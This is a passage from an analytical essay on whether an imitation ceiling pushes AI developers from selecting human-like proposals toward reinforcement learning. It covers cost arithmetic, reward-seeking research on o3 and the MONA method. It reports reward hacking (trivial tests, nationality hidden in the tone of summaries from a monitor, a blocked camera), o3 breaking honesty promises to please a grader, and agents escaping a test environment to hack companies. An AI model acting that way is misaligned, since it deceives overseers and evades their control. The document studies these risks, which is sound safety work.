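A hospital could build a similar simulator of its emergency department from patient records. It would count beds and minutes fairly well, but it might leave out how tired the nurses get, and a search that ran for many rounds would probably find plans that exhaust them. A human manager would notice the problem in a familiar plan, but might not in a fourth-round plan unlike any they had seen. The hospital could instead try each round's winner on a ward before asking for variations on it. With month-long trials, the four rounds in the example would take at least four months, and the manager would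 still have to choose which of each round's hundred plans to try.

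## Would a ceiling push developers toward unconstrained optimization?

Developers might abandon human-like proposals because of a ceiling or for an unrelated reason, such as price. Their actions since 2024, and the reasons they gave, help show which applies.

### Training and performance competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) splits competitiveness into two parts. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

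Selecting among human-like proposals adds little to the cost of training. Language model developers already train a base model on human text, so the main extra work is building a selector. WebGPT's selector was trained on about 16,000 comparisons, which took contractors around 2,700 hours, a small expense for a large laboratory. Hubinger expected reinforcement learning to cost much more than language modelling when it requires difficult simulations or interaction with the real world.

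Performance is the harder test. Hubinger's definition doesn't mention running costs, but a system that needs 64 samples per answer may be too expensive for many jobs even if its answers are excellent. Selection can therefore fail either because its answers aren't good enough, which is the ceiling argument, or because they cost too much.

Hubinger also points out that if powerful AI can't be built without reinforcement learning, it hardly matters that language modelling is easier. In 2020 Hubinger considered it an open question whether powerful AI requires reinforcement learning, and suggested that an AI might learn to act as an agent by imitating people, who are already agents.

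### When training pays for itself

Suppose best-of-N and a model trained by reinforcement learning give equally good answers. Let T be the one-time cost of the training, c the cost of one sample from the original model, and d the cost of one answer from the trained model. After Q questions, selection has cost QNc and training has cost T + Qd. The two are equal when

Q = T / (Nc − d).

OpenAI's summarization project used about 320 GPU-days, or 27.6 million GPU-seconds, for reinforcement learning. If the model trained this way and the model used for selection each take one GPU-second to write a summary, and selection uses 64 samples, then training takes less total compute than selection after about 439,000 summaries. A service that writes a million summaries a day would reach that point in under eleven hours, while a hospital that wanted one plan a week would take more than 8,000 years.

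The result also depends on how much text the trained model generates. Reasoning models often produce long chains of thought. If each answer took 20 GPU-seconds, the break-even point would rise to about 628,000. At 64 GPU-seconds or more, training would never break even.

This calculation leaves out the cost of choosing among drafts, which is small if a reward model does it but large if a human overseer has to read every draft. A developer who wants cheaper answers would therefore probably replace the human overseer long before giving up human-like proposals.

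### Why developers turned to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to reasoning language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that the leading laboratories were still scaling it up massively in mid-2026.

OpenAI's reasons in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* are mainly about capability. More reinforcement learning consistently improved results, as did more computation per answer. OpenAI also mentions a kind of convenience, since people had to design o1-ioi's selection procedure by hand. The company wanted to see whether a model could develop its own strategies.

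Training also helped on tasks where AlphaCode's kind of selection wasn't available. HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 realistic programming projects, has no public tests for filtering candidates. On these projects, the first-attempt success rate of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. On 500 real software problems, o3, which was trained with much more computation than o1, scored nearly 23 points higher.

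DeepSeek gave a similar reason, which Silver and Sutton quote. The company wrote that, with the right incentives, a model develops advanced problem-solving strategies without explicit teaching.

None of these reasons is about cheaper answers, and a rough calculation suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to save money on contests. It drew 10,000 samples per subtask for o1-ioi and 1,024 per problem for o3. If a problem has five subtasks and each sample costs ten cents, drawing fewer samples saves about $4,900 per problem. If the extra training cost $10 million, it would pay for itself after about 2,000 problems, and the olympiad sets six a year. Both prices are invented, and OpenAI could also spread the training cost over the model's other uses.

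A developer who uses reinforcement learning to gain capability may still mostly gain efficiency. Yue and colleagues found that it greatly raised success with one attempt but added very little coverage, so much of the gain was in finding the same solutions with fewer samples. To show that training has raised capability, a developer has to compare the trained model with the original model when the original has many samples and a good selector. OpenAI's comparison of o3 with o1-ioi can't show whether training adds capability beyond what selecting among human-like proposals can achieve, because both models had learned from rewards.

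### The case that imitation cannot go far enough

Silver and Sutton give the ceiling as their reason for moving beyond human data. They also argue that useful human data is running out, because developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the data that could improve a strong system. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

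They object to human judgement, but not when it is made after the event. For example, they accept someone's report that a cake was tasty if that person has eaten it. Nurses could therefore help train the hospital system by reporting how a plan had worked on their ward.

Both researchers have since started companies based on similar ideas. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. These are the clearest cases of developers choosing reinforcement learning because they believe in a ceiling, though their belief doesn't show that the ceiling exists.

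The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in an interview with Sutton that imitation gives a system a good starting point for learning from experience, but Sutton disagreed. Patel later argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous and complement each other. AlphaProof gives his view some support because it began with human proofs, although AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. But if Patel is right that imitation is useful at the start of training, that still gives developers no reason to keep the proposals human-like afterwards.

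In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes agrees that such agents could become superhuman but argues that nobody knows how to control them. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the reward for helping someone get fitter might include the number of steps the person takes. Byrnes replies that the AI could earn this reward by attaching the person's step counter to a paint shaker.

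Developers usually deal with such failures by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working, and profits to keep growing, until a system is capable enough to foresee the correction and plan around it. If he is right, developers could not tell from their commercial success that they should have kept a constraint.

Byrnes also thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence of good behaviour, because they mostly inherit their habits from human text. Agents that learned mainly from experience would not inherit those habits. This is a reason to value human-like proposals even where they perform worse.

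Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach would give people fewer chances to intervene and could make AI harder to interpret. They hope that developers can correct a bad reward gradually, and that the time needed for real-world trials will slow self-improvement. In programming and mathematics, a trial may take seconds, so the time needed for trials offers little reassurance there.

### How reinforcement learning changed o3's behaviour

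Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, a risk of training on rewards. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it predicts the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves like one that follows the developer's intentions.

To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

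They used two versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

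On a set of 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as training continued, though this varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, its behaviour changed comparatively little. The experiments don't show how the released version of o3 would behave, because that version had safety training. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training is enough, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets the highest score, leaving the training nothing to correct.

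Reward-seeking would also make selection less safe. If the hospital manager picks from fifty drafts by an imitator, a draft that exploits the manager's blind spots does so mostly by chance. A reward-seeking model could write all fifty drafts to exploit them. A developer who adds reinforcement learning may therefore lose more of the original protection than it appears, even with the human overseer still in place.

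OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident in July 2026. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident fits the pattern Højmark and colleagues describe, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause.

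### MONA, a middle course

Developers can also use reinforcement learning without rewarding final outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term, so the training favours the action with the highest value of

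reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. It must not depend on what happens after the step.

Suppose a hospital AI earns rewards for shortening the recorded wait. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it might learn to delay registering patients so that the clock starts later. With MONA, the shorter recorded wait would not reinforce the earlier decision to delay registration, so the AI would learn to do this only if the manager thought it was a good idea.

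In the first of three small experiments with MONA, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. A developer looking only at training scores would have chosen the worse model.

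The second experiment concerned loan applications. The model had to summarize each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA made decisions about as accurately as possible without using nationality.

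The third was a simple simulated world in which a program earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one block, but a program trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in a second. The program trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended.

The researchers also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, they let a fixed copy of the model finish each decision and used the copy's success as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. MONA therefore works because it judges actions before their consequences are known, which is the practice Silver and Sutton say creates a ceiling.

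MONA's proposals don't have to be human-like. The overseer only needs to see why a step would help, which is often easier than thinking of it, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA could outperform imitation and even reach superhuman performance. But a move like AlphaGo's move 37, whose value surprised the experts, would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to its tests.

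The evidence is still limited. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think the risks are still limited and better monitoring is enough. They wrote this in January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

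### Why a ceiling need not force the move

Many buyers, like the hospital, need only good human-level work. But developers tend to sell one general model to many kinds of customers, so the most demanding uses can determine how they train it for everyone. Developers are also demanding users themselves. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A small improvement in programming may be worth a great deal to such a company, even if the hospital would never notice it. This is probably the best reason to expect a ceiling to matter commercially.

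If best-of-n sampling takes too much compute, a developer can train a student model on the selected answers, as the reply to Jermyn's post suggested. In the summarization example, choosing the best of 64 samples for each of 10,000 posts would take 640,000 GPU-seconds, or about 7.4 GPU-days. Training on the 10,000 winners would take additional compute, but each later summary would need only one sample. This removes much of reinforcement learning's compute advantage if the student matches the winners' quality on posts it hasn't seen.

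Some customers will also accept lower performance in return for predictability. Google's choice of AlphaEvolve's readable scheduling rule doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for readability, because the rule also performed better than the alternative. Customers would probably give up the most performance where a rare failure can do serious harm, as in a hospital.

### Making rivals bear the same cost

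A developer may want to keep its AI's proposals human-like but fear losing customers to rivals that drop this constraint. Suppose two laboratories each earn $10 billion if both keep the constraint and $8 billion if both drop it. If only one drops it, that laboratory earns $13 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Each laboratory earns more by dropping the constraint whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn $8 billion. A penalty of more than $4 billion for dropping the constraint would make both keep it.

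Axios describes the pace of AI development as the same kind of dilemma. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). The letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

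Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed principles for legislation, most recently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One is a waiting period before a new leading model may help to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic is therefore willing to accept some delay alone, but its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the one it wants for everyone.

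The critics disagree about who should impose restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, says that laboratories can slow down without asking for anything in return. In the two-laboratory example, a company that slowed down while its rival did not would earn $4 billion instead of $8 billion.

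Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability could work like the penalty in the example if courts made developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Constantin adds that strict European liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. But liability is a poor deterrent against a disaster too large for the developer to pay for.

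Political support is uncertain. According to Karpf, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Axios cites the huge investments that depend on continued progress and fears that a slowdown in the United States alone would give China the lead.

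These policy proposals concern the speed of development, and a waiting period wouldn't require anyone to keep a model's proposals human-like. A rule that did would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can check when a company starts using a model, but they would need to examine its training data and rewards to find out whether it still imitates people. Still, the debate shows that some developers would accept limits on their own work if their rivals had to accept them too.

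### How to tell why a developer switched

The best evidence that a ceiling led a developer to switch to reinforcement learning would be a test the developer ran before switching. The developer would take a model trained only on human text, then increase the number of samples and improve the selector until the results stopped improving. If they levelled off below what the developer needed, and the developer then chose reinforcement learning even though it made each answer more expensive, the ceiling would be a convincing explanation. The developer would also have to check some of the failures by hand, because a weak selector can make the results level off even when good answers are among the proposals.

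The order in which developers apply reinforcement learning to different problems is also evidence of why they use it. If they mainly want cheaper answers, they should use it first in services that handle millions of similar questions. If they mainly want to get past a ceiling, they should start with rare, difficult problems where one good answer is worth a lot. If hand-designed selection is too much work, they should switch first where selectors are hardest to build. AlphaProof and OpenAI's contest systems fit the second pattern. However, mathematics and programming also have automatic checks that make reinforcement learning easier, so developers may have chosen them for convenience.

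Distillation could more clearly separate the effect of a ceiling from the effect of price. A developer could train one model to imitate the best of many human-like samples and another by reinforcement learning, until answers from both cost the same. If customers were equally satisfied with both and the developer still chose reinforcement learning, neither price nor a ceiling on current tasks would explain the choice. If only the reinforcement-learned model could solve problems that customers would pay to have solved, and more samples from the imitator didn't help, the developer would have a reason to switch to reinforcement learning even if sampling became cheaper.
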